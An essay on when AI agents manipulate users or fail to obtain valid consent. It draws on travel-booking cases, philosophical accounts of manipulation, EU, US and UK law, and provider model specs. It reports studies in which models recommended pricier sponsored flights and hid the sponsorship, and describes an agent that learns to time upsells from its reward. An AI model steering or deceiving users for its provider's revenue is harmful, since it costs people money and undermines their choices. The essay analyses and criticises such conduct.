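The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) treats which influences are manipulative and when manipulation is immoral as separate questions. Sunstein, in *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, adds that manipulation may sometimes be justified even if there is something wrong with it. For example, few people would object to police officers manipulating a kidnapper by tricking them.

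### Hidden influence

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware. Manipulation can cost people money, but Susser and colleagues think the deeper harm is to autonomy, a person's ability to act on their own reasons.

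The silent insurance fits this definition because the traveller approves a total without knowing what it includes. If the agent had bought the policy without asking for any approval, that would still be wrong, but it would be an unauthorized purchase rather than manipulation, because there would have been no decision to influence.

The gate upgrade is harder to classify because the traveller sees the offer but not the reason for its timing. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that people may not know how a system decides, how its developers trained it, or even that it is operating, and that it's unclear which of these matters. If a hidden reason for the timing is enough, the upgrade is manipulative. The disclosed default is not manipulative, as long as the traveller reads the note.

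This account neatly separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Carroll and colleagues argue that someone who knows about an influence and meaningfully agrees to it is being persuaded, while someone who knows but doesn't agree is being coerced. Current AI research often takes the same approach. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface for exposing manipulative tactics, defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user.

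The philosopher Michael Klenk argues that manipulation can also be open. In *(Online) Manipulation*, he discusses a father who keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She may know exactly what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels the trip. Klenk also discusses an expert in online marketing who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. She understands the targeting and tries to ignore it, but begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

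Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation when the victim notices it. A car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride would no longer be a manipulator once the buyer saw what he was doing, even if he carried on as before. Defining manipulation this way could encourage governments to teach people to spot it instead of restraining the companies that practise it.

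A defender of the hidden-influence account could reply that the salesman tries to manipulate but fails, and that the father uses pressure, which can be wrong for other reasons. That is a reasonable way to use the words, but it means a provider can't show that a disclosed default is fair merely by showing that it isn't manipulative.

### Reflection and faulty states of mind

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2015) calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. This definition makes manipulation a matter of degree and doesn't require secrecy. People often feel justifiably betrayed when they find out they were manipulated.

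On this account, the gate upgrade is clearly manipulative, because the agent relies on the appeal of immediate comfort. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), Sunstein describes people who think of their future self almost as a stranger, and says that others can manipulate them into harming that stranger. One example is a traveller who enjoys the upgraded seat today but has to pay for it next month. The disclosed default is less manipulative because the note prompts some thought, but the provider still benefits from travellers who don't bother to untick a box.

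It is hard to decide how much reflection is enough. People don't deliberate over every aisle seat, and Klenk objects that they often have good reasons to act without reflecting. Sunstein's recent definition, given in the same interview, calls manipulation a form of trickery that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective choice. He seems to count more than deception as trickery, since his example is a joking guilt trip about how sad he will be if readers dislike his book, which is an open tactic. If trickery did require deception, the disclosed default would no longer count as manipulation.

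Werner's *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* summarises the philosopher Robert Noggle's view that a manipulator intentionally makes someone's attitudes fit less well with the standards that the manipulator accepts for such attitudes. For example, beliefs should be true, and fear should match the danger. The silent insurance produces a false belief about what the total covers. The disclosed default produces a false belief only if the traveller takes the tick as sincere advice, which the provider knows it isn't.

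The gate upgrade involves no false belief about the seat or the price. Noggle's later paper, *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), may help, because it argues that manipulative pressure works only on people who act against their own better judgement, such as a traveller who thinks "I shouldn't" and accepts anyway. But a traveller with present bias may sincerely think, at the gate, that the upgrade is worth the money. We can call this a mistake only if we assume the traveller judged better the day before.

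Because Noggle's test uses the influencer's own standards, an adviser who honestly but wrongly believes that everyone needs insurance gives bad advice without manipulating anyone. This result is sensible for human advisers, but the test is harder to apply to a language model, which may not accept any standards in the sense the test requires.

### Indifference to a person's reasons

Klenk defines a manipulator as someone who aims to get a person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and who doesn't care whether the method reveals to that person any reasons they have for doing so. The manipulator would have used the method even if it revealed none. Klenk first called this carelessness but, as *Rethinking Manipulation* explains, later changed the word to indifference because "carelessness" wrongly suggested that manipulators are lazy. Manipulators can plan very carefully and still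 not care whether their victim sees a good reason to act.

All three cases count as manipulation on this account. The provider in the disclosed default chose the tick because it sells policies, and the note doesn't change that motive. Another provider might check that the traveller's card offers no cover, then use an identical screen to help the traveller see why the policy is useful. That wouldn't be manipulation, so an auditor can't always classify a request from the screen alone.

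The definition is broad enough to include parents who distract small children instead of reasoning with them, and officials who set a pension default because defaults work better than explanations. Klenk accepts this and suspects that such manipulation is often permissible.

If someone at the provider designed each case deliberately, the four accounts give roughly these verdicts:

| What makes an influence manipulative | Silent insurance | Gate upgrade | Disclosed default |
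|---|---|---|---|
| It is hidden and exploits a weakness | Yes | Yes, if a hidden reason for the timing is enough | No, if the traveller reads the note |
| It engages too little reflection | Yes | Yes | To a small degree |
| It produces a faulty state of mind | Yes | Only if the traveller makes a mistake by accepting | Only if the tick passes for sincere advice |
| It is indifferent to the person's reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes |

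### When nobody intended the influence

Now suppose nobody designed the gate upgrade, and the agent learned the timing because its training rewarded accepted offers. Noggle and Susser et al. both require intention, so on their accounts this may not be manipulation, although the traveller is just as badly off. Klenk's blog post *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* requires only that the influence isn't accidental, so recommender systems and generative AI could count as manipulative.

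Carroll and colleagues analyse such cases by asking about incentive, intent, covertness and harm separately.

An AI system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training, as it does for the upgrade agent. But an incentive isn't enough for manipulation, since a system may never learn to act on it. It isn't strictly necessary either, since a system with random settings could, with a tiny probability, behave manipulatively by chance.

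Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They don't mean that it has a mind, and they still hold its designers responsible. One test for intent is to change the effects of the system's actions and see whether it adapts. If the traveller began to accept more upgrades at breakfast and the agent moved its offers to breakfast, the earlier timing at the gate was probably intentional. Without a requirement of intent, a single offer the agent made at the gate while trying random times could count as manipulation.

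Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Researchers can't measure it just by asking people, because they may misunderstand the system or agree with whatever the question suggests.

Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, a system harms a person if the person would have been better off overall had it not acted. By this test, the gate upgrade harmed the traveller, because the comfort was worth less than the bill. The comparison is harder when the system changes what people want. Whether a traveller who has learned to love business class is better off depends on values as well as measurements.

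Carroll and colleagues don't combine the four elements into a final definition. Separating them is still useful, because a provider can remove an incentive without first deciding whether its agent has intent. The provider could, for example, stop rewarding the upgrade agent for every accepted offer.

### What makes consent valid

Valid consent requires that the person knows what they are agreeing to, agrees voluntarily, is competent to decide and has a real option to refuse. A person can fail to give valid consent even if nobody manipulates them, for example by misreading a clear question.

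Richards and Hartzog, in *The Pathologies of Digital Consent* (2019), name three kinds of defective consent: unwitting, coerced and incapacitated. A traveller who approves a total that includes undisclosed insurance has, at best, consented to the insurance unwittingly. Consent may be coerced when a service offers a take-it-or-leave-it choice and the person can't realistically go without the service. A young child who uses a parent's AI travel agent to buy an upgrade could be giving incapacitated consent.

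Whether someone has a real option to refuse depends on what they would lose by refusing and who caused that loss. Nallur, Renaud and Gudkov (2024), in *Nudging Using Autonomous Agents*, propose that people should always be able to refuse a nudge without artificial penalties. An agent that deletes the whole itinerary when the traveller refuses insurance imposes such a penalty. Losing an airline fare that really does expire at midnight is different, because the agent didn't create the deadline.

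The gate upgrade shows that an offer can be manipulative without making consent invalid. The traveller's consent seems valid because they are a competent adult who knows the price and can say no, but several accounts call the offer manipulative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines consent, but they agree much less about which influences are manipulative. It helps to treat both manipulation and the validity of consent as matters of degree. A mild influence may not invalidate consent to a cheap, refundable upgrade, but the same influence would be a serious problem in a decision about surgery.

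The traveller's silence is weak evidence of consent to the disclosed default. A traveller who read the note and left the box ticked has arguably consented, but one who never noticed the note has not, and the provider's records look the same for both.

Richards and Hartzog argue that digital consent is most valid under three conditions: people rarely have to choose, they can easily imagine the possible harm, and they have a reason to take the choice seriously. Buying a non-refundable flight meets all three for most travellers, but approving the hundredth command in a coding session doesn't. The programmer has clicked "yes" all afternoon, can't easily picture any particular danger from a file name such as "setup.py", and usually faces no immediate consequences for a careless click.

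Agents can't easily meet all these conditions at once. An agent that asks less often may have to put more into each request, which makes any single harm harder to picture. Vivid warnings can also steer people, as when manipulators make the failure to buy life insurance vivid and unappealing, an example Sunstein gives. An AI travel agent that describes a stranded family and a €9,000 hospital bill makes the harm easy to imagine, but it should be equally clear about how rarely this happens and what the traveller's card already covers.

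A request can meet all three conditions and still mislead. The traveller may book hotels only rarely, understand the cancellation terms and care about the money, yet never learn that a similar room costs €95. Richards and Hartzog would keep consent, but they think the law relies on it too much and should do more to make companies worthy of trust.

### Three practical criteria

A provider can ask three questions about a particular request, even if it can't settle which definition of manipulation is right. Each question helps identify some bad practices but has counterexamples.

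**Would the agent have asked the same way without the provider's incentive?** The silent insurance fails this test if an agent with no commission would have asked about the policy. An auditor can check this by changing only the commission, as suggested earlier.

A request can be manipulative even if the agent would word it the same way without a commission. Suppose a charity builds an AI travel agent that earns nothing from insurance. Its designers want everyone to have cover, so the agent writes, "Think how your mother will feel if something happens and you aren't insured." This passes the test because no commission influences the wording, but it is still a guilt trip. The test can also fail an honest request. The sentence "We earn €25 on this policy" would disappear if there were no commission, yet including it helps the traveller.

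**Would the user accept the method if the agent explained it?** Few travellers would be happy to read, "We waited until the gate because you refuse upgrades the day before." This test is close to Sunstein's point about betrayal, and it identifies methods that work only while people don't understand them. But Nallur and colleagues cite research in which making a nudge visible didn't reduce its effect, so a well-intentioned designer has little reason to hide one.

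People may also reject a fair method. *Brave New World* (Sunstein, 2024) describes reports that tell households how much energy they use. The reports save people money on average, but some would pay not to receive them. A traveller might likewise hate an agent that shows the year's total spending on upgrades before offering another. That dislike is a reason to let the traveller turn the figure off, but it doesn't make an accurate figure manipulative. Acceptance can also result from manipulation. For example, a lonely user might accept any method from an agent that has spent months acting as a friend.

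**Would the user endorse the result later?** Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people whether they approve of a change after it has happened. This can reveal unwanted purchases that a high acceptance rate hides.

Suppose the agent silently buys the €29 policy, a strike cancels the flight, and the insurer pays out €400. The traveller is delighted, but the agent still spent the money without saying so. Another traveller might buy the same policy after the agent asks fairly, have an uneventful trip and regret the €29, though the agent did nothing wrong. Most readers in the book experiment kept their books after the debriefing, but this proves little, partly because the influence itself can produce later approval.

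A request can pass all three tests and still use a tactic that people often call manipulative. Suppose a traveller tells the agent, "Nag me until I book. I always leave it too late." The agent would nag even if it earned no commission, the traveller has accepted the method, and the traveller is glad afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists continual nagging among common manipulative tactics, but under Carroll and colleagues' distinction, this is persuasion, because the traveller knows about it and agrees. Since this depends on the traveller's agreement, the traveller must also be able to end it. Nallur and colleagues ask how someone who has consented to nudging once, perhaps through a default, would know they can withdraw.

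### Should an agent nudge people for their own good?

The traveller who asks to be nagged has chosen the nudge. An agent might also nudge people who never asked, because it predicts that they will be better off. This is paternalism, which means influencing people for their own good without relying on their own judgement of what is good for them.

Sunstein defends some paternalism of this kind. Suppose a car costs $800 more than another but saves $8,000 in fuel over ten years. A buyer with present bias may choose the cheaper car and regret it. An AI system with information about the buyer's needs could mark the efficient car as the best choice while leaving the others available. Sunstein thinks such help should be tailored to the individual, because measures aimed at everyone can fail to help the people who need them. Calorie labels, for example, seem to have less effect on people with self-control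 problems than on people without them.

Sunstein distinguishes several degrees of paternalism. A moderately paternalistic system might show an "Are you sure?" prompt or require extra clicks when someone picks a pension plan with high fees. Dark patterns use the same devices, and Sunstein acknowledges that a self-serving system could steer people into the high-fee plan. He therefore wants legal safeguards against deception and manipulation.

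Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, objects that even well-meant guidance can erode autonomy. If AI systems routinely frame people's choices, people's own priorities shape their lives less and less, which Koralus calls "autocomplete for life". People also learn from one another's different choices, so if a few systems nudge millions in the same direction, everyone could be slower to discover mistakes. Koralus would prefer AI that asks questions to help people examine what they want.

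The objection is strongest when someone's goals are unsettled, as when they are choosing a career. It is weaker for the car buyer, who wants to save money and has only overlooked the fuel bill. Open-ended questions also take attention, which someone booking a hotel may not want to give.

Defenders of nudging reply that no way of presenting options is neutral, since any list of hotels has to put one first. Koralus quotes Sunstein's conclusion that "both choice architecture and nudges are inevitable", so it is pointless to hope to avoid them.

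Koralus answers that unplanned influences differ from designed ones. Many old cities grew street by street, and it would be odd to conclude from them that urban planning is inevitable. Wording also makes little difference to many choices. Where defaults matter, a form can require an answer, though Koralus accepts that people don't have enough attention to make every decision this way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a related point using the example of a man on a crowded subway train. He can't avoid bumping into people, but this doesn't entitle him to push a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, that some influence is unavoidable doesn't justify using it for just any purpose.

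The distinction between planned and unplanned influence is harder to maintain for an AI agent, because its provider can measure how each ordering and default changes what people choose. If a provider knows that the order in which its agent lists hotels costs travellers money, and keeps that order, it can no longer call the effect unplanned. The provider still doesn't have to decide what is good for each traveller, because the agent can order the hotels according to the traveller's request. If a traveller typed "nothing too expensive", the agent has a reason to list cheaper hotels first.

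## Legal duties and developers' own rules

A human travel agent who secretly takes €25 from an insurer for selling a client a policy has usually broken a legal duty, even if the client is happy with the policy. The company behind an AI travel agent usually has no such duty, so a traveller who objects to the same commission has to rely on consumer and privacy law, much of which lawmakers wrote with websites in mind.

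### What a human agent owes

Agency law governs people who act on behalf of someone else, whom lawyers call the principal. In the United States, courts look to the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a widely respected summary of the case law. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, pick out four of its duties as the most relevant to AI:

- **Loyalty:** the agent acts only in the principal's interest. An agent who serves several principals needs the informed consent of all of them.
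- **Disclosure:** the agent passes on facts that the principal would want to know.
- **Care:** the agent is as competent and diligent as others who do the same work.
- **Obedience:** the agent stays within the authority granted and follows lawful instructions.

A separate rule forbids undisclosed commissions. An agent who breaks these duties may have to give up the profit as well as pay for any harm. According to *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), a conflict of interest breaches the duty of loyalty whether or not it causes harm. The human travel agent's client therefore doesn't have to show that the policy was a bad buy.

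### Should AI providers owe the same duty?

In *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) argue that the US Congress should impose a duty of loyalty on the companies that train the models behind agents and on those that offer the agents to users. The duty would not fall on the software, which has no legal personality and no money to pay damages. Courts are unlikely to create the duty themselves, because under agency law the principal is expected to control the agent directly.

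The proposal would require companies to disclose commissions and similar arrangements that could influence the agent. Companies could not steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests. They would need informed consent to use data from a task for any other purpose, such as advertising. The agent would have to ask the user before taking some high-stakes actions.

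Genasci Smith and colleagues think disclosure alone is too weak, because users rarely see the options an agent passed over and may not be present when it decides. By contrast, the Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* recommends that policymakers ensure either that agents work for users or that users understand when an agent works for a corporation.

Cheong and colleagues doubt that agency law can do this job. A human agent has one mind and usually one principal, while several companies shape an AI agent through its training, hidden instructions and tools. If the agent picks the wrong hotel, a court may not be able to tell which company caused the mistake. An AI agent also can't reliably disclose its reasons, since the explanation a model writes may not match how it reached its answer. Licensing and malpractice cases have established what a reasonably careful doctor would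 do, but there is no such standard yet for AI agents.

They add that undivided loyalty could be dangerous, because an agent that put its user above everything else might ignore safety rules. This objection is weaker than the others, because human agents don't have to follow unlawful instructions either, and a law could forbid a provider to favour its own commission while still letting it block fraud.

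Both papers reject suing the software, and Cheong and colleagues also look to statutes that divide duties among several companies, such as the US law on investment advisers. The harder disagreement is about proof. Cheong and colleagues suggest that when the company holds the evidence, courts could presume fault or make the company prove it was not at fault. Without such rules, a duty of loyalty might exist in law but rarely be enforceable.

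The earlier insurance example shows why. The tilted agent stopped asking once the commission reached €20. Suppose a provider that earns €25 has to return it whenever someone discovers the tilt. If that happens one time in ten, the provider still keeps €22.50 on average, so its agent still won't ask. The chance of discovery would have to exceed 20% before the agent started asking. At a 1% chance, the provider would have to pay more than €500 for each discovered policy to have the same effect.

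Genasci Smith and colleagues similarly expect private lawsuits to achieve little, because users can't see most breaches and lose little from each one. They want companies to report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency. They would also limit the duty to tasks users have delegated and start with health care and finance. The duty might therefore not cover, at first, their own example of disloyalty, an agent that books a more expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning better ones.

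Companies may reply that models are too complex for anyone to guarantee their loyalty. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* answers that this would be a reason not to deploy agents, not a reason to leave them unregulated. This argument goes too far if it treats every mistake as proof of disloyalty. But a provider can stop instructing its model to favour sponsors without understanding everything about how the model works.

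### Agents that users control

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) propose changing who controls the agent. They distinguish a representative, who acts for one side, from a go-between, who deals with both and may profit from each. They expect most successful agents to be "platform agents", which companies such as Amazon and Google run in their own interests. Their alternative is an "agent advocate" that acts only for its user and runs on the user's device or in an encrypted private cloud.

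This would require capable open models, affordable computing power, and rules that stop platforms from shutting out other people's agents. Kapoor and colleagues also propose credentials that could certify an agent's duty to its user, and clearing houses to help resolve disputes between agents.

They acknowledge that many people may prefer the convenience of a platform's agent, and that a company that starts by selling loyal agents could later change its business model. With an open model, users can escape such a change more easily by moving the model to another host. But most travellers won't inspect a model or rent a server, so they would still have to trust somebody.

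Removing the provider's commission also doesn't make an agent good at resisting other companies. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) tested 17 open-weight models as personal agents that dealt with platforms for simulated users. The models had more trouble with the platforms' requests for data and the users' consent rules than with ranking options. Adding a checklist or a software firewall closed at most a small part of the gap between these models and a simple rule-based agent. The most faithful models were also the least intrusive, so loyalty didn't require constant questions.

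### How models handle a conflict of interest

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when a company's interests conflict with the user's. Each of 23 models played a flight-booking assistant whose instructions encouraged it to favour certain airlines because they paid commission, but didn't require it to. The model had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. The researchers picked the sponsored airlines at random, so a model's opinion of a particular airline couldn't explain the results.

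All but five models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. Rich users haven't agreed to pay more, though a provider might defend the difference by arguing that they can better afford the loss.

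In a further experiment, Wu and colleagues varied the commission from 1% to 20% and gave the user's wealth in dollars. They summarised each model's choices with an equation:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra cost ÷ user's wealth) + γ × (commission rate × ticket price)

Here α is the model's general readiness to recommend the sponsored flight, β is the weight it gives to the user's money, and γ is the weight it gives to the company's. For Gemini 3 Pro, β was 2.57 and γ only 0.01. Most models' recommendations changed with the user's wealth, but less consistently with the size of the commission, perhaps because many already recommended the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission could add little. The test suggested earlier varies only the commission. An auditor who used it to compare a 10% commission with a 20% one might find no difference in an agent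 that favours every sponsor, so the comparison has to include an agent with no sponsor.

When users asked to book a particular flight, every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers. But when models mentioned a sponsored flight, they hid the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, and hid the flight's price 21% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never recommended a payday lender to someone in financial trouble, while the other models did so at least 60% of the time, but it hid the sponsorship of flights about 98% of the time when it mentioned them.

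Many models recommended fewer sponsored flights when told to consider only the customer, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often still recommended more than 90%. *Just Ask for a Table* repeated the experiments on twelve models and found that a short request from the user removed the preference for sponsored products in all of them, except when the products were harmful, such as predatory loans. A user desperate for money is also unlikely to know the right request.

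These results look worse than those from Li's simulated shoppers, where a mild commercial instruction changed nothing. But Li's instruction only mentioned the platform's interest, while Wu and colleagues asked models to prioritize the sponsors. Their experiment shows how readily models follow a company's request, but not that they favor a provider's revenue without being asked. Newer models may also behave differently.

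According to Li, Davood Wadi and Yu Ma's *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (2026) reports an experiment that varies the party for whom a shopping agent acts. The phrase "role-induced sponsorship bias" in its subtitle attributes the bias to the role the model is given. Wu and colleagues cast every model as the booking company's assistant, so their main results can't show how the same models would treat sponsors if they worked for the traveller.

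### European rules on consent and extra charges

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent to the use of personal data by four elements. Consent must be

1. freely given, so the person has a real choice. Making a service depend on consent that the service doesn't need counts against this;
2. specific to a purpose;
3. informed, which includes knowing who will use the data and why;
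4. unambiguous, through a statement or a clear affirmative action.

A company must be able to prove that a person consented, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Alexa took consent by voice but sent people to a settings page to withdraw it, which seems to conflict with the second requirement.

In the 2019 Planet49 case, the EU's Court of Justice applied the requirement that consent be unambiguous to defaults. A German company had run an online lottery with a pre-ticked box that allowed cookies to track participants. The court held that leaving the box ticked wasn't valid consent, because nobody could tell whether a participant had read the text or even noticed the box. This reasoning applies even more strongly when an AI agent leaves a hotel's data-sharing box ticked and the traveller never sees the page. It doesn't settle whether consent is valid when the agent ticks an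 empty box, which depends on whether the agent can consent for the traveller at all.

Consent is only one of the GDPR's legal grounds for using data. A hotel can use a guest's name without separate consent when providing the room, because the contract requires that use.

EU law requires flight sellers to present optional extras, such as insurance, clearly at the start of the booking and to add them only if the customer opts in. In 2012, the Court of Justice applied this rule to ebookers.com, a travel site that automatically added another company's cancellation insurance to the price of a flight. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, which covers many other purchases, consumers can get an extra payment back if the trader treated their failure to reject a default option as agreement to pay.

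These rules apply regardless of why the seller chose the default or whether it harmed anyone. Disclosing the commission in a note beside the box is not a defence. The disclosed default from the previous section would therefore still be unlawful for a flight, even though it isn't manipulative on the hidden-influence account.

### European rules on manipulation

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers a much wider range of behaviour. Under its general test, a practice is unfair if it falls short of the professional care expected of a trader and is likely to make the average consumer take a transactional decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken. Separate provisions cover misleading statements, misleading omissions and aggressive pressure. Hiding a commercial purpose can be a misleading omission.

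In law, the average consumer is reasonably well informed and attentive. This benchmark works well for a practice that everyone sees, but less well for an agent that treats a tired traveller differently from a rested one. Under the European Commission's 2021 guidance, a highly personalised practice can even be judged from the perspective of the one person targeted.

The Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their free and informed decisions. The ban may not cover a private assistant, because the Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for users and spreads it to the public, as a marketplace or social network does. The ban also does not apply to practices that the GDPR or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already covers, and those laws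 cover much of what a commercial agent might do.

The AI Act has applied its own bans since February 2025. The ban on manipulation requires all of the following:

- the AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- the aim or the effect is to distort a person's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- the person takes a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have taken;
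- the decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

Another ban covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This ban also requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but it does not require a deceptive technique. Companies that break either ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

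A regulator doesn't have to prove that a provider wanted to distort anyone's behaviour, because the effect is enough. The harm must also be significant, though, and €29 for insurance hardly qualifies. The Act's preamble includes harm that accumulates over time, which might cover an agent that sells someone unwanted extras for years. Being tired at the airport isn't one of the listed vulnerabilities, although being deep in debt could be.

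The Commission plans to fill some of the gaps with a Digital Fairness Act, which would cover dark patterns and other online consumer problems. Its work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states then have to agree on a text, so the Act can't protect travellers yet.

In November 2025 the Commission also proposed changes to the GDPR and the AI Act. The GDPR proposal would let people refuse cookies with one click, and stop a website from asking again for the same purpose for at least six months. This would prevent the repeated asking described earlier, but only for requests about data. The proposal would also let software signal a person's choices to websites, so a traveller could set a preference once and have an agent or browser communicate it. The AI Act proposal would mainly delay and simplify the duties for high-risk systems,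 and would leave the two bans above unchanged.

### The American approach

The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices by almost any business. A practice, including an omission, is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning something likely to affect what the consumer does. Wu and colleagues cite a 2020 complaint against LendEDU, a website that presented its rankings of financial products as objective but based them on payments from companies. An agent that calls a sponsored hotel "the best match for you" could be deceptive in the same way.

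A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. A small loss to each of many people can count as substantial injury. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent to show that a practice is unfair or deceptive.

A provider could still avoid liability when a court weighs the benefits against the harm. In the earlier example of 100 travellers, buying insurance without asking caused €400 of harm and saved €200 worth of attention. If the provider persuades the court that each question takes €5 worth of a traveller's attention rather than €2, the saving rises to €500 and outweighs the harm.

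In its largest recent case about consent, the FTC alleged that Amazon had enrolled people in Prime, its paid subscription, without their consent and made it hard to cancel. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds, without admitting wrongdoing. It also had to give customers a clear button for declining Prime. The case relied partly on a law covering online sales in which the seller treats a customer's silence as acceptance. The law requires these sellers to disclose the terms before taking billing details, get express informed consent before charging, and offer a simple way to stop recurring charges.

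The evidence in that case was strong because millions of people had seen similar screens and the FTC had internal messages in which employees discussed unwanted sign-ups. An agent that writes new wording for each request leaves no standard screen to use as evidence. If it learned by itself when people say yes, there may also be no message in which an employee suggested the tactic.

Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that the FTC's cases against AI companies have mostly concerned exaggerated claims about products, rather than agents that favour their providers. The FTC's guidelines on endorsements require companies to disclose connections that might affect how much weight people give a recommendation, but it is unclear how they apply when an agent buys without recommending anything. Senator Mark Warner proposed the AI AGENT Act in June 2026, and it was still a discussion draft in August.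 It would forbid agents from benefiting their providers to the user's detriment.

Several states have stricter rules on data. In California, agreement obtained through a dark pattern isn't consent. The law defines a dark pattern by its "substantial effect" on a person's autonomy or choice, so a design can qualify even if the company didn't mean to steer anyone. In 2025, the state's privacy agency fined Honda $632,500 for several violations, including a cookie tool that took two steps to refuse advertising cookies but one to accept them. Like the GDPR, these laws protect choices about data and wouldn't stop an agent from preselecting insurance.

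### British guidance on agents

The UK kept most of the GDPR after leaving the EU and has its own law on unfair commercial practices. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first going to court.

The authority's 2026 guidance on AI agents tells businesses that they are responsible for what an agent does with customers, much as they are for an employee, even if another company built it. A 2026 report on agentic AI from the Information Commissioner's Office, the privacy regulator, likewise says that organisations using agents remain responsible for complying with data protection law. A shop therefore can't avoid responsibility by blaming its chatbot's supplier. These rules are less useful when a traveller uses their own agent to deal with an airline that has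 never heard of the company behind the agent.

### Applying the rules to two decisions

Suppose one AI travel agent buys the €29 policy without asking because the agent's provider earns a €25 commission, while another preselects the policy and states the commission beside the box. The table shows the likely problems under each rule, assuming both travellers are booking a flight.

| Rule | Insurance bought without asking | Insurance preselected, with a note |
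|---|---|---|
| Duty of loyalty, if a law extended it to providers | Proving that the commission influenced the agent | Deciding whether the note produced informed consent |
| EU opt-in rule for extras | Deciding whether the agent's click counts as the traveller's | None: the traveller had to opt out |
| EU unfair-practices law | Finding a decision by the traveller that the practice distorted | Proving that the average consumer would have chosen differently |
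| AI Act ban on manipulation | Significant harm | Significant harm, and a deceptive or manipulative technique |
| FTC deception | Showing what the provider led the traveller to expect | Deceptive only if people are likely to miss or misread the note |
| FTC unfairness | Weighing the loss against fewer questions | Showing that travellers couldn't reasonably untick the box |

The law is clearest about preselecting a policy, the more open of the two practices. Lawmakers had seen many pre-ticked boxes and banned them for particular purchases and for consent to data use. An agent that buys without asking may help the airline comply. The airline can offer an empty box, as the law requires, and the agent can tick it. The airline then has a record of an active choice, and the traveller has to argue that the agent had no authority to make it.

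Most rules on manipulation also depend on a distorted decision, but the traveller made no decision about the insurance. A regulator could point instead to the traveller's earlier decision to use this agent, which they might not have made if they had known about the commission. This argument is stronger if the provider advertised the agent as impartial.

The commission's influence is the hardest part to prove, because an error or an inferred permission would leave the same record. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) turns five duties of a human agent into automatic checks on an AI agent's records, and counts a negotiation as successful only if the agent gets the right outcome without breaching any of them. Such checks can show that an agent disclosed a secret or exceeded its instructions, but finding out why it stayed silent about insurance requires comparing it with the same agent without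 the commission. The provider can easily make that comparison, but the traveller can't, which supports Cheong and colleagues' suggestion of shifting the burden of proof.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

AI companies also write rules for their own models. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the company's rules on October 29, 2026, based on five values: following what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting human agency, and taking care over the people affected. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI's earlier *Sharing the latest Model Spec* told models to avoid "steering users with an agenda".

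Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, is more explicit about manipulation. It rules out influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses a person's reason, and treats it as a warning sign if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling people how it was influencing them. This resembles the earlier test of whether the user would accept the method if the agent explained it, which the gate upgrade fails.

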